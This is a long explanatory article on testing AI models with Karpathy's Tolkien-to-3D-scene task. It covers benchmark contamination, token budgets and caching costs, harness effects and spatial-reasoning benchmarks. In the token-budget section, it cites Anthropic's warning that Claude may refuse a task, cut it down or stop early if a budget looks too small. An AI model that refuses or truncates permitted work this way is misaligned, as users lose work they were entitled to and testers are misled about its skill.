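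Castillo also looked for signs of a memorized picture. Pelicans on bicycles were the only combination that faced right in all 21 drawings, but so did 20 of the 21 pelicans on scooters, 81% of all bicycle drawings and 78% of all pelican drawings. Photographs of bicycles tend to show the right side because the chain is there. Details also recurred in drawings of other animals. Every flamingo on a boat was drawn with a sun, and 38% of the otters on planes wore scarves.

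Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, called this excellent work and said his own spot checks had never come close to it. The experiment is good evidence against crude cheating, but the uncertainty is large. The intervals around the extras averaged about 0.6 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a boost of half a point on a five-point scale. Intervals this wide were hard to avoid with only three drawings of the key pair from each model.

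The whole experiment cost about $80, or 8 cents a drawing. Halving the intervals would take roughly four times as many drawings and cost about $320. A few dozen more pelicans from GLM-5.2 alone would cost much less and test the one result that looked slightly suspicious.

Even with more money, the regression could only compare each lab with the average of the seven. If all seven had trained on Willison's prompt to the same degree, the pelican on a bicycle would have looked like an easy subject in the regression, and no lab would have stood out. The raw rank of 42nd is evidence against this.

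The experiment also can't detect training on SVG drawing in general. If a lab trained its model on random animals riding random vehicles, the model would improve across the whole grid, and its results would look like those of a model that just draws well. Castillo considers this kind of training more plausible, and Google openly works on SVG. It may not count as cheating, since drawing better SVGs is a useful skill, but it makes the drawings a poorer guide to a model's other abilities. A grid of 3D scenes would have the same limitation if, as some users suspect, Anthropic trains Claude heavily on three.js.

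### A control grid for texts

The tester can apply Castillo's design to the Middle-earth test by varying how well known the text is. In the grid below, each row has one kind of content and each column one level of exposure. The newly written texts are invented examples.

| Content | Famous text | Obscure text | Newly written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party, a neighbour who once vanished, rumours of a hoard | Opening of *The Lord of the Rings* | A feast and a returned traveller in a forgotten novel | A beekeeper who lives inside a dyke announces a feast. She once vanished for a winter, and people think her cellar is full of clocks |
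| A slow fall past furniture | Alice falls down the rabbit hole | A similar descent in a little-read fairy tale | A postman sinks down a dry well lined with wardrobes |
| A stranger arrives with luggage | The old sailor reaches the inn in *Treasure Island* | An arrival in an out-of-print memoir | A diver drags a crate into a mountain hostel |

The three texts in a row should be about equally long and name about as many objects, with one main event of the same kind. Finding the obscure ones will take the most work. The tester then writes a checklist of, say, ten things that each text requires and counts how many appear in the scene. Suppose that three models get these average scores, which are made up:

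| Model | Famous | Obscure | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Model A gains three points on the famous texts, and B gains one. If the famous texts were just easier, A and B should gain about equally, so A's larger gain suggests recall. A tester who used only the famous texts would rank A well ahead of C, although C does better on everything else. If a fourth model scored 9 on the famous texts, 9 on the obscure ones and 6 on the new ones, the tester should suspect that the obscure texts were also in its training data, or that the new ones were badly matched.

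The hidden-name test can check in advance whether a work is obscure to a model, if the work is long enough to supply passages. *Experimental Narratives* (2023), a comparison of human and AI storytelling, applied the test to fiction about people who create artificial humans and found that GPT had apparently not memorized every such work available online. A text can therefore be suitable even if it is on the web. Genre is also a rough guide to how well a model knows a text. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 identified 24% of the names in books from before 1923 and nearly as many in science fiction and fantasy, but only 3% in romance novels and 2% in English-language fiction from outside the US and Britain.

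A quicker check is to search the web for phrases from the book. Chang and colleagues searched for ten-word strings from each book and found that the number of results correlated closely with GPT-4's score for older books (a rank correlation of 0.74 on Google, where 1 would be perfect agreement), but less so for newer ones (0.37). Both checks cover only a book's words, though, and a model that fails to supply a name could still reproduce the look of the film.

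The grid has the same weakness as Castillo's regression. If all the models have memorized Tolkien equally well, his text will look easy. Two extra runs help with this. In one, the tester asks for the opening of *The Lord of the Rings* without supplying any text. If the scene comes out much the same, the paragraph contributed little. In the other, the tester changes the paragraph so that the rumoured treasure is up a tower by a river. A model that works from the supplied text will build the tower, while one that relies on memorized text may still build Bilbo's hill and tunnels. Bubeck's team used a similar method when they removed the horn from GPT-4's unicorn. It also helps to list everything in a scene that appears in the original story but not in the supplied text, such as the ring.

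Cost is the main obstacle. Nine texts, three runs each and two models make 54 scenes. These would cost up to $540 at Karpathy's limit of $10 a scene and take 108 hours at his two hours each, though many could run at once. A grid as large as Castillo's would cost up to $10,080. A small text grid can reveal only large effects. The altered paragraph needs just a few scenes, so it is a sensible first test for anyone short of money.

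### Secret prompts and unpublished texts

Keeping the test private is a simpler protection. In April, Willison tried one of his secret backup tests on Qwen, a flamingo on a unicycle. A lab can't deliberately train for a prompt it doesn't know about, so Qwen's success counted in its favour. But publishing the result meant the prompt was no longer secret, and by July Castillo's public grid contained both flamingos and unicycles.

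AI labs will learn of any prompt that becomes popular. *161 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”* (Willison, 2026) describes a Google demonstration of Gemini 4 Carbon in which the player explores the company's campus as a pelican on a bicycle. Willison has also published his Yonkers prompt repeatedly, so it will soon need a check like Castillo's. Steve Cosman, a programmer, has tried to pollute the training data with a public collection of mislabelled pictures, in which "Pelican Riding a Bicycle #1" is a bear on a snowboard. Willison approves of the collection in *155 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”* (2026).

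If the prompt stays secret, though, other people can't repeat the test and have to trust the person who ran it. The tester can reduce this problem by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the text before the run and the text itself afterwards, so readers can confirm that nobody swapped it. Secrecy is also incomplete, because the company that hosts a model receives every prompt.

For the Middle-earth test, the equivalent of a secret prompt is an unpublished text. One reader of Karpathy's post suggested a passage from an unreleased book set in an invented world. A model can't have memorized that passage, but it can still fill gaps in the description with details from books it knows. The beekeeper's home in the dyke is similar enough to Bag End that this could happen, and a round green door on it would suggest that the model had borrowed from Tolkien.

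Using a new text for each round of testing would also make the results not directly comparable with those from earlier rounds. To compare them, the tester would have to run the older models again on the new text, which is possible only while their makers still offer them.

### Copyright and refusals

Another user repeated Karpathy's task with about the first page and a half of *Neuromancer*, William Gibson's 1984 science fiction novel. Opus 5 declined to use the text verbatim because of copyright but still produced a scene, which the user found interesting.

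One trial can't show how often this happens, but it matters when comparing models. If one model narrates the original words and another paraphrases to avoid them, viewers will be comparing different scripts, and might mark the second down for straying from the book when it paraphrased only as a precaution. Tolkien's text carries the same risk, because *The Lord of the Rings* is still in copyright in Britain and the United States. A tester who wants to publish a scene with its source passage may also need permission.

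A public-domain text removes these difficulties. The model has no copyright reason to refuse, and the tester can print the whole prompt, which nobody can do for Karpathy's run. However, models know famous public-domain books best, as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* shows, so using one makes the recall problem worse. An obscure old book that passes the hidden-name test avoids both the copyright and recall problems. A paragraph that the tester writes and lets everyone reuse also avoids both, at least until the next models train on it.

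## Setting the budget and the tools

Karpathy stated one limit for his run, a million tokens or about $10. This doesn't specify which tokens count or what the model may do with them, so two testers could both keep to it and still run very different jobs. They would also have to agree on the effort level, the time allowed, the harness, the ready-made assets the model may use and how much a person may help. Kobsik (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 pushes prompt-to-game AI from rough color blocks*, points out that nobody controlled the number of attempts in that week's browser games, so testers should agree on that number too.

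### How a user sets a token budget

Claude has had a beta setting for token budgets since the spring of 2026. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a developer calling the model from a program can set a total budget of 20,000 tokens or more. Anthropic's servers then add a running countdown to the conversation, which the model uses to pace itself and finish within the budget. The setting works with Opus 5 but not inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, which can cap a session in dollars instead. If Karpathy used Claude Code, he must have set his limit some other way, perhaps by writing it into the prompt.

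The countdown covers the model's reasoning, its tool calls, the results the tools return and the text it writes. It counts each token once, even though the harness has to resend the whole conversation each time a tool returns a result, because an LLM keeps no memory between requests. In Anthropic's example, a model makes three requests while checking some code. The harness sends about 20,820 tokens in all and the model generates 15,000, but the budget falls by only 19,000.

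The budget is also advisory, so a model may exceed it to finish something. Anthropic does enforce a hard limit, but it applies to the output of each request separately. Anyone who needs a firm limit on the whole job has to add up the usage across requests and stop the run.

In an earlier version of the same page, from June, Anthropic warned that Claude may refuse a task, cut it down aggressively or stop with a partial result if the budget is clearly too small. A tester could therefore mistake a sparse scene for a lack of skill when the model had planned for a small budget. Anthropic advises running some typical tasks with no budget, recording how much they use and setting the initial budget near the top of that range.

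### What a million tokens costs

Anthropic's *Pricing* confirms that Opus 5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Reasoning counts as output, and screenshots count as input. Karpathy's $10 comes out exactly if a quarter of the tokens are output:

750,000 input tokens × $5 per million = $3.75

250,000 output tokens × $25 per million = $6.25

Karpathy didn't explain his figure, so the quarter is a guess that matches it. The same million tokens would cost $5 if they were all input and $25 if they were all output.

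The finished program takes up about 6% of the budget. Its 5,500 lines, at an estimated 10 to 12 tokens each, come to 55,000 to 66,000 tokens. (Anthropic's rule of thumb is four characters to a token, which would make these lines 40 to 48 characters long, a normal length for code.) Writing them once would cost about $1.50. Tolkien's text adds at most a few hundred tokens. Any other tokens the model used went on reasoning, error messages, screenshots, rereading its own files and rewriting code that didn't work.

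### How 690 million tokens can cost $423

The two large Opus 5 jobs from the same week cost far less per token than these prices seem to allow. The 3D game used 690 million tokens for $423, or 61 cents per million, and the cycling race used 1.2 billion for $863, or 72 cents per million. New input tokens for Opus 5 cost at least $5 per million.

The explanation is almost certainly cached input. When a request begins with exactly the same tokens as the previous one, the server can load its saved work for that part instead of computing it again. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* follows a small bug fix that takes five requests, each containing the entire conversation so far. The model processes only the new part at full price and reads the rest from the cache at a tenth of the input price, or 50 cents per million tokens for Opus 5. Saving new tokens to the cache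 costs a quarter more than ordinary input.

An invented run shows how fast the repeats add up. Suppose a model makes 100 requests, and each one adds 7,500 tokens of tool results and 2,500 tokens of output. Anthropic's countdown would record exactly one million tokens. The bill would be:

| Type of token | Millions of tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.25 | $25.00 | $6.25 |
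| New input, saved to the cache | 1.00 | $6.25 | $6.23 |
| Old input, read from the cache | 49.25 | $0.50 | $24.63 |
| Total | 50.50 | | $37.11 |

New input comes to a million tokens because each piece of output returns as input in the next request. The run is one million tokens by one count and 50 million by the other. By the larger count, it costs 73 cents per million tokens, very close to the rate for the cycling race.

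If Opus 5 did all the work at list price, at least 97.5% of the game's tokens and 95% of the race's must have been cache reads, given the low average price per token. That leaves at most 17 million new tokens for the game, so comparing the game's 690 million tokens with Karpathy's one million exaggerates the difference. The game cost about 42 times his budget, and the race about 86 times.

Both sets of figures come from 新智元, which doesn't name the developers or divide the tokens by type, but itemised bills from other jobs show the same pattern. *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)* (Willison, 2026) estimates that a game built by OpenAI's model used 700,700 input tokens, 148,000 output tokens and 32.5 million cached tokens, at a cost of $23.28. That is about 70 cents per million tokens with cached tokens included, though the game fits within Karpathy's budget if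 only new tokens count.

Konrad's *Cost Rollup* reports a larger bill for a programming job in which one Claude session directed 58 others. The job used 1.13 billion tokens, 94.5% of them cache reads. Output made up less than 1% of the tokens but a fifth of the cost. Konrad calculated the cost at older prices, which were three times those of Opus 5 in every category. At Opus 5's prices, the job would have cost about $1,293, or $1.15 per million tokens. That rate is higher than the cycling race's but of the same order of magnitude.

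A cost estimate based on a token total can be off by a factor of ten or more if we don't know how the tokens were counted. Kobsik reports that Pankaj Kumar's Minecraft clone, also made with Opus 5, used 25 million tokens. That would cost $17.50 at 70 cents per million, or $250 at Karpathy's $10 per million.

Karpathy probably didn't count the tokens the model reads again with each request. Once the conversation held about 60,000 tokens of code, 16 more requests would have used up about a million tokens on the code alone, and a two-hour job with repeated checks needs far more requests than that. But if he counted only new tokens, the bill could exceed $10, because cache reads are charged too.

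How much they add depends on the harness. Many harnesses replace a long conversation with a summary. In the invented run, summarizing every 20 requests would cut the bill from $37 to about $17, plus a little for the summaries. A pause of more than five minutes can raise the bill, because the cache on an ordinary developer account expires after that time. If that happened halfway through the run, reloading the conversation would cost about $3 instead of 25 cents.

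### Tokens, dollars, effort and time

A token budget is enough for comparing two runs of the same model in the same harness. For comparing different models, a dollar budget is usually better, because companies divide text into tokens differently and charge different prices for them. Prices also change between generations. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for Opus 5.5, and cut the price of cache reads by 60%, to 20 cents per million. The invented run would cost about $20 on the newer model, so a fixed sum would buy nearly twice as much work. That is fair if the question is what $10 buys this year. Someone who wants to know whether the model has improved should give both versions the same number of new tokens.

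Two models set to the same effort level don't necessarily cost the same to run. In Ziva's *Godot Benchmark 2* (2026), three models received the same prompt, game specification and packs of ready-made 3D objects, and all ran at high reasoning. Opus 5 cost $65.64 and took 56 minutes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost $9.79 and took 28, and OpenAI's cheaper Terra cost $2.27 and took 11. Only Opus 5's result felt like a game to the reviewer, but the same money would have paid for six attempts by Sol. The comparison is a good guide to what each model does when left alone at that setting, but not to which would make the best game on a $10 budget.

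Even when the model is the same, the effort level has to stay the same too. The cost of Fable 5.1's pelican ranged from 10 cents to $3.30 depending on the effort level. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that at higher effort Claude not only reasons for longer but also reads more files, checks its work more and gets further through a long task before going back to the user. In the Middle-earth test, a model at a lower effort level could leave a window floating because it didn't go back to check.

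A time limit is a poor substitute for any of these other limits. On Ziva's game, Opus 5 used more than six times Karpathy's budget in less than half his two hours. Users can also pay double for a faster mode of Opus 5, so a strict time limit would favour those who paid for speed. A time limit is still useful for stopping a stuck run.

### Shumer's critic loop

Karpathy fixed the budget and accepted whatever quality came out, while Matt Shumer's prompt for the browser shooter that began the wave fixed the quality and left the budget open. In the three-paragraph prompt, as 新智元 describes it, Shumer first demands a shooter at the level of the *Call of Duty* series, with every frame up to the standard of a big-budget commercial game. He then tells the model to give each part of the job to a sub-agent, a separate session with its own conversation, and to keep working in a loop. Finally, he assigns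 another sub-agent to act as a critic and send back anything that falls short.

The prompt doesn't specify an architecture, a list of files or a sequence of steps. The main agent divides the game into small pieces, and the critic compares each piece with a real example and identifies the biggest gap. The comparison is meant to keep the model from stopping too early. This is sensible because a model asked only to make something good could stop at any point and call the result good.

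This design is expensive partly because a sub-agent starts without the main conversation, so it may have to reread files that another session has already read. The main session also grows as reports come in, and Anthropic notes that every pass of a Claude Code loop includes the whole conversation. In Konrad's job, the directing session alone used 488 million tokens and accounted for a third of the bill.

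Another problem with using the loop to compare models is that the critic determines when to stop. If each model supplies its own critic, a model with a lenient critic will finish early, spend less, and produce a worse game for reasons that have little to do with its 3D skills. A dollar cap would help. Each model would then have to choose how to divide its $10 between criticism and building, which is a fair thing to test in an agent.

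### A $6.75 film of the *Odyssey*

A 90-second film of Homer's *Odyssey*, drawn entirely in text characters, is closer in size to Karpathy's run. *The Making of THE ODYSSEY* describes how Kimi K3, Moonshot's model, built it in Claude Code over 145 turns and 125 minutes, for $6.75. The model wrote a small program for drawing on a grid of characters, then used it to make 12 scenes and 2,172 frames. It repeatedly checked and corrected its drawings, and at one point it stopped patching the scenes and revised them all.

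The film is much better documented than the Tolkien scene. Its documentation names the harness and gives the number of turns and the actual cost, whereas Karpathy gave a limit. It also shows why elapsed time is an unreliable measure. Moonshot's servers rejected the model's requests 495 times because it was sending too many, and it had to retry each time, so some of the 125 minutes was spent waiting. The documentation omits the total number of tokens, so we can't tell whether the film would have fitted within a million.

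Human help is harder to measure. The model made the pictures by itself from a one-sentence brief. In a later session it added narration, music and sound effects with ElevenLabs, and someone asked for an older narrator after hearing the first. The request was small, but a model working alone would have had to make that judgement itself. Testers who allow such requests should keep the earlier version, as Willison did when he fixed a glaring bug in his raccoon game with two short messages and left the original online.

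The published details of these runs compare as follows.

| Run | Model | Time | Cost | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolkien scene | Claude Opus 5 | about 2 h | budget of about $10 | limit of 1 million, counting rule not stated |
| *Odyssey* film, pictures only | Kimi K3 | 125 min | $6.75 | not stated |
| Raccoon game | GPT-5.6 Sol | 52 min | $23.28 | 33.3 million, 97% cached |
| Ziva's survival game | Claude Opus 5 | 56 min | $65.64 | total not stated, 99% of input cached |
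| 3D game | Claude Opus 5 | not stated | $423 | 690 million |
| Cycling race | Claude Opus 5 | not stated | $863 | 1.2 billion |

### Is it a test of the model or the harness?

The *Odyssey* film used one company's model in another company's harness, the software around the model. Most demonstrations use a model and a harness from the same company, which raises the objection that a good scene may depend as much on the harness as on the model. A harness controls when the conversation is summarized, whether sub-agents are available and how the model sees its work. It may also include tools that amount to extra assets.

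In *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5*, Willison (2026) gave the same prompt to two models in different harnesses. Fable 5, working in Claude Code, made a game about a single raccoon collecting coins and fish in a back yard. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in OpenAI's Codex, made a game about a museum robbery in which the player rescues two other raccoons and steals a golden sardine. Willison thought Sol's game was much better. But Codex was running in a mode that makes heavy use of sub-agents, and it had an image generator for the textures, so the difference may come from the model or from its setup.

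For many people this objection doesn't matter. Someone choosing between a Claude and a ChatGPT subscription will use each model in its own company's harness, so that's the right way to test them. The objection is serious only when a tester draws a conclusion about the model alone, as people did with the pelican test. Such conclusions were safer there because Willison usually ran the prompt without tools.

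A tester can compare models by keeping the harness fixed. *LLM Racing Games* uses the same three.js prompt for a driving game with every model, in the same harness (OpenCode) and with the same limit on conversation length. A tester can also compare harnesses by running one model in several of them. Neither test is conclusive, because a model may do best in the harness its makers trained it to use. If Claude did better in Claude Code and GPT did better in Codex, a tester who tried only one harness could pick the wrong winner.

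The full design tests both models in both harnesses, with three attempts per combination, for a total of 12 scenes and a cost of $120 at Karpathy's limit. A cheaper choice is a plain harness that can edit files, run the code in a browser and return screenshots, with no sub-agents or image generator. Each model would probably make a worse scene than its makers could get from it, but the differences would be easier to attribute to the models. The tester should publish the full log with the scene, as Willison did for the Codex run, so that others can see which tools the model used and count the tokens.

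## How the model turns a paragraph into a moving 3D scene

A 3D program needs a size, a position and a colour for everything it draws. Tolkien's opening gives almost none of these, so the model has to make them up and keep them consistent. The code and measurements below are illustrative, not taken from Karpathy's published source, but any three.js scene of this kind involves much the same steps.

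### From a sentence to a list of shapes

The model has to choose visible things to represent Bilbo's announcement of his party and the village gossip about it, because neither has a shape. It might show a hobbit on a doorstep, long tables and lanterns in a field, and pairs of neighbours turning towards each other.

Everything on the list then needs a size on the same scale. If one unit is a metre, a hobbit is roughly one unit tall and a table top should be about half a unit high. A table built for humans would reach nearly to the guests' shoulders.

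Three.js draws these things as meshes. Three.js' *Fundamentals* explains that a mesh combines a geometry (the corner points of a shape), a material (how its surface looks) and a position, orientation and size. The library has ready-made boxes and spheres but no tables, so the model might build a party table from a flat box and four thin ones. Game developers usually load image files to give surfaces a pattern, but Kobsik says the patterns in that week's Opus 5 games come from shaders, small programs that calculate the colour of a surface.

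Several meshes can share one geometry and one material, so forty lanterns need only one sphere, one yellow material and a loop that chooses forty positions. One user's Opus 5 landscape has millions of blades of grass, all from a single file. The 5,500 lines of code in Karpathy's scene are therefore a poor guide to how many objects it contains.

### Placing a round window

In a three.js position, (x, y, z), y points up by default. The library keeps all the objects in a tree called the scene graph, in which an object can have a parent. Its position is then measured from the parent, so that a car's wheels move with the car. For Bilbo's house, the model would normally create a group and make the turf, door and windows its children:

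```js
const house = new THREE.Group();
house.position.set(10, 0, -4);
house.rotation.y = Math.PI / 2;  // a quarter turn
scene.add(house);

const pane = new THREE.Mesh(roundShape, glass);
pane.position.set(0, 3, 4);      // measured from the house
house.add(pane);
```

Suppose the house is a dome of turf with a radius of 5 units, centred at ground level, and the window is 3 units up. At that height the dome's surface is √(5² − 3²) = 4 units in front of the centre, so the window's local position is (0, 3, 4).

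Three.js finds the window's place in the world from the parent's transform, meaning its scale, rotation and position:

world position = parent's position + parent's rotation applied to (parent's scale × local position)

The scale here is 1. A quarter turn about the upright axis moves a point from (x, y, z) to (z, y, −x), so the window's (0, 3, 4) becomes (4, 3, 0). Adding the house's position, (10, 0, −4), puts the window at (14, 3, −4).

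If the model used the dome's radius as the window's depth, without accounting for how the turf slopes back as it rises, the local position would become (0, 3, 5) and the world position (15, 3, −4). The window would hang in the air one metre in front of the turf. The program would still run without an error, and the window would look almost right from straight ahead.

The mistake is easy to make because even the correct centre point doesn't give a good window. The lower half of an upright pane 1.2 units across would be buried, since the turf at its bottom edge is about 4.39 units out. Moving the pane forward to 4.4 uncovers the bottom edge but leaves a gap of 0.93 behind the top edge. The model has to tilt the pane or add a short tube behind it, though the text doesn't mention a tube.

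Mistakes in assigning parents can be much larger. If the code adds the pane to the scene instead of the house, three.js treats (0, 3, 4) as a world position, 16 units from where the pane belongs. According to three.js' *Object3D*, `add` keeps an object's local position when giving it a new parent, while `attach` keeps its world position. A model that picks the wrong command can put the pane far from the house.

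Scale can also cause trouble, because an attached object inherits its parent's scale. In the solar system example in Three.js' *Scene Graph* tutorial, attaching the Earth to a Sun enlarged five times makes the Earth five times as large and five times as far away. Similarly, if the model made Bilbo's dome by enlarging a small sphere fivefold and then attached the window to it, the window's position would change from (0, 3, 4) to (0, 15, 20).

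The windows in Karpathy's scene are close enough to the house that a small depth error seems more likely than any of these larger mistakes. Anyone could check this by reading the source code.

### What the camera sees

Once the objects are in place, the scene needs light. Some three.js materials ignore lights and look flat, while others stay dark without one. Shadows are off by default for every object, so the model has to turn them on. A shadow helps a viewer see whether a lantern is resting on a table or floating above it.

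The camera has a position, a direction and a frustum, the region of space it captures. The frustum is a pyramid with its tip cut off. Its shape depends on the angle of view, the proportions of the picture, and the nearest and farthest distances at which objects can appear. The library's renderer turns whatever is inside the frustum into a flat picture.

During an argument about Karpathy's scene, one commenter posed a puzzle to show what placing objects for a camera involves. A viewer stands at (−2, 3, 5) and looks in the direction (2, 1, −1). Which object is in front, the one at (4, 5, −8) or the one at (6, 4, 3)?

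The viewer's position has to come off first, which leaves offsets of (6, 2, −13) and (8, 1, −2). The depth of each object is how far along the line of sight it lies. To get it, multiply the offset by the direction, number by number, add up the results and divide by the direction's length, √6 or about 2.449:

(6 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 13 × 1) / 2.449 = 11.0

(8 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 2.449 = 7.8

Dividing each object's depth by its straight-line distance gives the cosine of its angle from the line of sight. The distances are 14.5 and 8.3, so the angles are about 40 and 21 degrees. The object at (6, 4, 3) is nearer and closer to the middle of the view, but it doesn't hide the other object because it is slightly to the right and the other is well to the left.

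The camera settings determine whether either object appears in the picture. The first camera in the three.js tutorial has a wide enough view to include both, but its far limit of 5 units is too short to reach either one. A model that copied those settings would place both objects correctly and get an empty picture. With a longer limit, a square picture and a 50-degree view, only the nearer object would appear.

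Another commenter objected that people would struggle with this sum too, and that game developers place things in relation to each other instead of working out coordinates. That's true, and three.js supports this approach. Its `lookAt` command points a camera at a chosen spot, and parent objects maintain many of the relations between things. The model can also write code to do the arithmetic. But three.js has no command for working out where the tables should stand so that Bilbo and the neighbours are both visible to the camera when the narrator mentions them.

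### Keeping time with the narrator

The program makes the scene move by redrawing it in a render loop. Each pass updates the objects, draws a picture and schedules the next pass through the browser. A lecture at UT Austin gives 60 pictures a second as the standard, so one minute of animation takes about 3,600 pictures.

The model doesn't describe each picture. It writes rules that give an object's state at any moment. If the narrator mentions Bilbo's disappearance between 12 and 14 seconds, the rule for fading him out could be:

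progress = (t − 12) / 2, kept between 0 and 1

opacity = 1 − progress

At 13 seconds he is half transparent. Rules for the camera and the guests can use the same clock, so everything happens in the right order.

The timing can go wrong if the code uses the wrong clock. The lecture's example turns a cube by a fixed amount in every picture, so the cube would spin twice as fast on a screen that refreshes 120 times a second as on one that refreshes 60 times. Three.js instead calculates the angle from the time since the page loaded. A narrated scene needs to take the time from the audio, because a viewer may press play late or pause halfway through.

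### Why hundreds of small decisions make a test

A whole scene can reveal small differences in reliability between models that a single window would not. Suppose a scene needs 300 decisions about placement. A model that gets each one right 99% of the time will make three mistakes on average and has only a 5% chance of making none. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has a 74% chance of making none. Real mistakes aren't independent, since one wrong parent object can displace a whole house, but a long task still reveals these differences better than a short one.

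The parts also have to work together. One user had long asked new models to build a pinball game. Earlier models produced all the right pieces but put a wall across the launch chute or made the flippers turn the wrong way. Opus 5 was the first to build a playable game in one attempt.

*Frontier3DBench* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the same problem on a larger scale. It gave 11 models 145 tasks in Blender and Unreal Engine, a program for making games. In fifteen of them, the models had to build a world to explore, with mechanisms a player could operate. Across all these worlds, the models averaged 83 out of 100 for individual mechanisms, but only 21 for leaving moving parts enough room and 30 for activities that needed several steps.

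Earlier models had similar trouble in three.js. *WorldCoder-Bench* (2026) has 2,026 three.js tasks and checks how each program behaves when someone uses it. On its main set of 205 tasks, the best model, GPT-5.4, passed 66% of the checks for required features but only 26% of the checks on what should change after an action. Broken chains of interaction were a bigger problem than missing objects.

Karpathy's scene avoids part of this difficulty because it plays like a film. The story continues even if a guest's arm passes through a table, whereas a blocked door in a game can prevent the player from going any further.

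### Spatial reasoning or practice with three.js?

People who defend Karpathy's test point to how much the paragraph leaves out. Tolkien didn't need to explain that tables stand on the ground or that guests face the person speaking. Kobsik similarly notes that the prompt for a snowboarding game made with Opus 5 didn't explain how a board slides over snow. The model has to supply such facts and turn them into coordinates.

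Critics argue that Anthropic has evidently trained Claude to write three.js, so a good scene shows only that it can do that. One noticed that nearly all the demonstrations on the day Claude Fable came out used the library, and suspected that insiders had made them. A model has plenty of three.js code to learn from, and could have picked up common arrangements of houses, trees and lights along with the commands.

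The demonstrations are weak evidence, though, because three.js scenes run in a browser and are easy to share. Some test results also count against the critics. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 17.5% on the main set of *WorldCoder-Bench*, eighth out of nine models. If Anthropic was already training Claude heavily on three.js, the training didn't help much with making programs behave correctly. But Opus 5 is a later model, and Anthropic could have changed its training in between.

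Kobsik also describes a user who compared Opus 5's rendering of a car on a dirt road with year-old output from Claude 4 Opus. The older model produced flat blocks of colour, while Opus 5 added mud tracks, plants and layered lighting. Public three.js code was already plentiful a year earlier, so that code alone can't explain the improvement. Opus 5 could have had extra training from Anthropic, a better grasp of what roads look like, or both.

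#### What happens outside three.js

Users report that Claude's skill carries over to other tools, which suggests that it doesn't come only from practice with one library. One got great results in Python by having Claude build and move raw meshes, and another found that Claude models were excellent in Blender. But someone who had taken up 3D printing found that Anthropic's best models made mistakes in both directions about whether objects would fit on the printer, and a simple slotted tray took several attempts.

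These reports are compatible, because an animation can look good with a table several centimetres out of place, but a tray is useless if its slots are in the wrong place. *Frontier3DBench* found a similar pattern in Blender. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 84 out of 100 for making objects from a written description, the best of all 11 models. It scored 67 for reproducing an object from several pictures and 58 for reproducing one from a single picture. Every model did worse at reproducing objects than at making them from text. The two kinds of task use partly different scoring, so the exact size of the drop means little.

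The models' scores for making objects from text all fell within about 8 points, but their scores for reproducing objects from several pictures were up to 26 points apart. This weakens the argument that the task is hard because the paragraph leaves so much out. If the text doesn't describe the tables, a model can choose ones it is able to build, so an open description may be easier than a precise one and less useful for telling models apart.

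*VoxelCodeBench* (Zheng and Bordes, 2026) is the most direct attempt to remove library practice as a factor. Models built objects from voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels, using a licensed tool whose source code isn't public. Each model received a description of 47 commands and two or three short examples. The 220 tasks involved placing simple shapes at given coordinates, constructing geometric forms such as spirals and cut-out solids, and making freer subjects such as animals and buildings. People judged whether the results matched the request.

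| Model | Placing simple shapes | Geometric construction | Freer subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 66.7% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.3% | 52.8% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 75.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.2% | 23.7% | 19.2% |

The two leading models could build recognizable things without having practised with the tool. They did much better on a cat or a castle than on a shape with an exact definition, like the newer models in Blender.

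Gemini's result supports the critics. Willison had preferred Gemini 3's pelican to its rivals', but the model came last here by a wide margin. When Zheng and Bordes gave it more examples of how to use the tool, its score on the freer subjects rose from 19% to 44%. Its first score had evidently understated its ability, because the commands were unfamiliar. For the same reason, a model that knows three.js very well will look better in Karpathy's test than one that reasons about space equally well but knows three.js less well.

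#### Turning words into positions

Tolkien's text describes spatial relations, such as tunnels inside a hill, and the model has to convert them into coordinates. *WorldBench* (Bakshi, 2026) isolates this step better than Karpathy's task does. Its prompt describes a floating island with ten regions, to be built in three.js. It places the snowy forest in front of the mountains and the volcano away from the desert, for example, but gives no coordinates.

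Five models scored between 13 and 18 out of 20 for placing the regions. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest total score for its island, mainly because of what its regions contained and how things moved, but it came fourth for placement with 15. Its mistakes included putting the highlands lower than the jungle. Writing rich three.js scenes and arranging them correctly may be partly separate skills, which would explain the difference in rank.

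The scores are weak evidence, however. Bakshi tested one island per model, and another AI model worked out the layout by reading the code. Where Bakshi could check that model's readings against a map of the island, it had read 61 of 76 pairs of regions correctly. Misreadings could easily account for a difference of two or three points.

*SpatialText* (2026), which tested models using only words, found that small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), often relied on how real places are usually laid out, even when the text described something else. This suggests how a model can produce a convincing place without reasoning carefully about space. The habit mostly helps with Bag End, because windows usually do belong in walls, but it would cause mistakes in a story with an upside-down house.

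Older and smaller models had particular trouble with changes of viewpoint. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), GPT-4o scored 2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 8% on a rotation task. Asking the models to reason before answering raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score on the viewpoint questions by 32 points but lowered Gemini's by 15.

A model may also describe a spatial relationship correctly without being able to use it. In *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a small Qwen model correctly reported how two objects were arranged in 35 of 47 scenes. When it had to work out the arrangement with one axis reversed, it got only 12 right. Turning Bilbo's house by 90 degrees requires the same kind of step, although three.js does the rotation itself if the model has set up the parent objects correctly.

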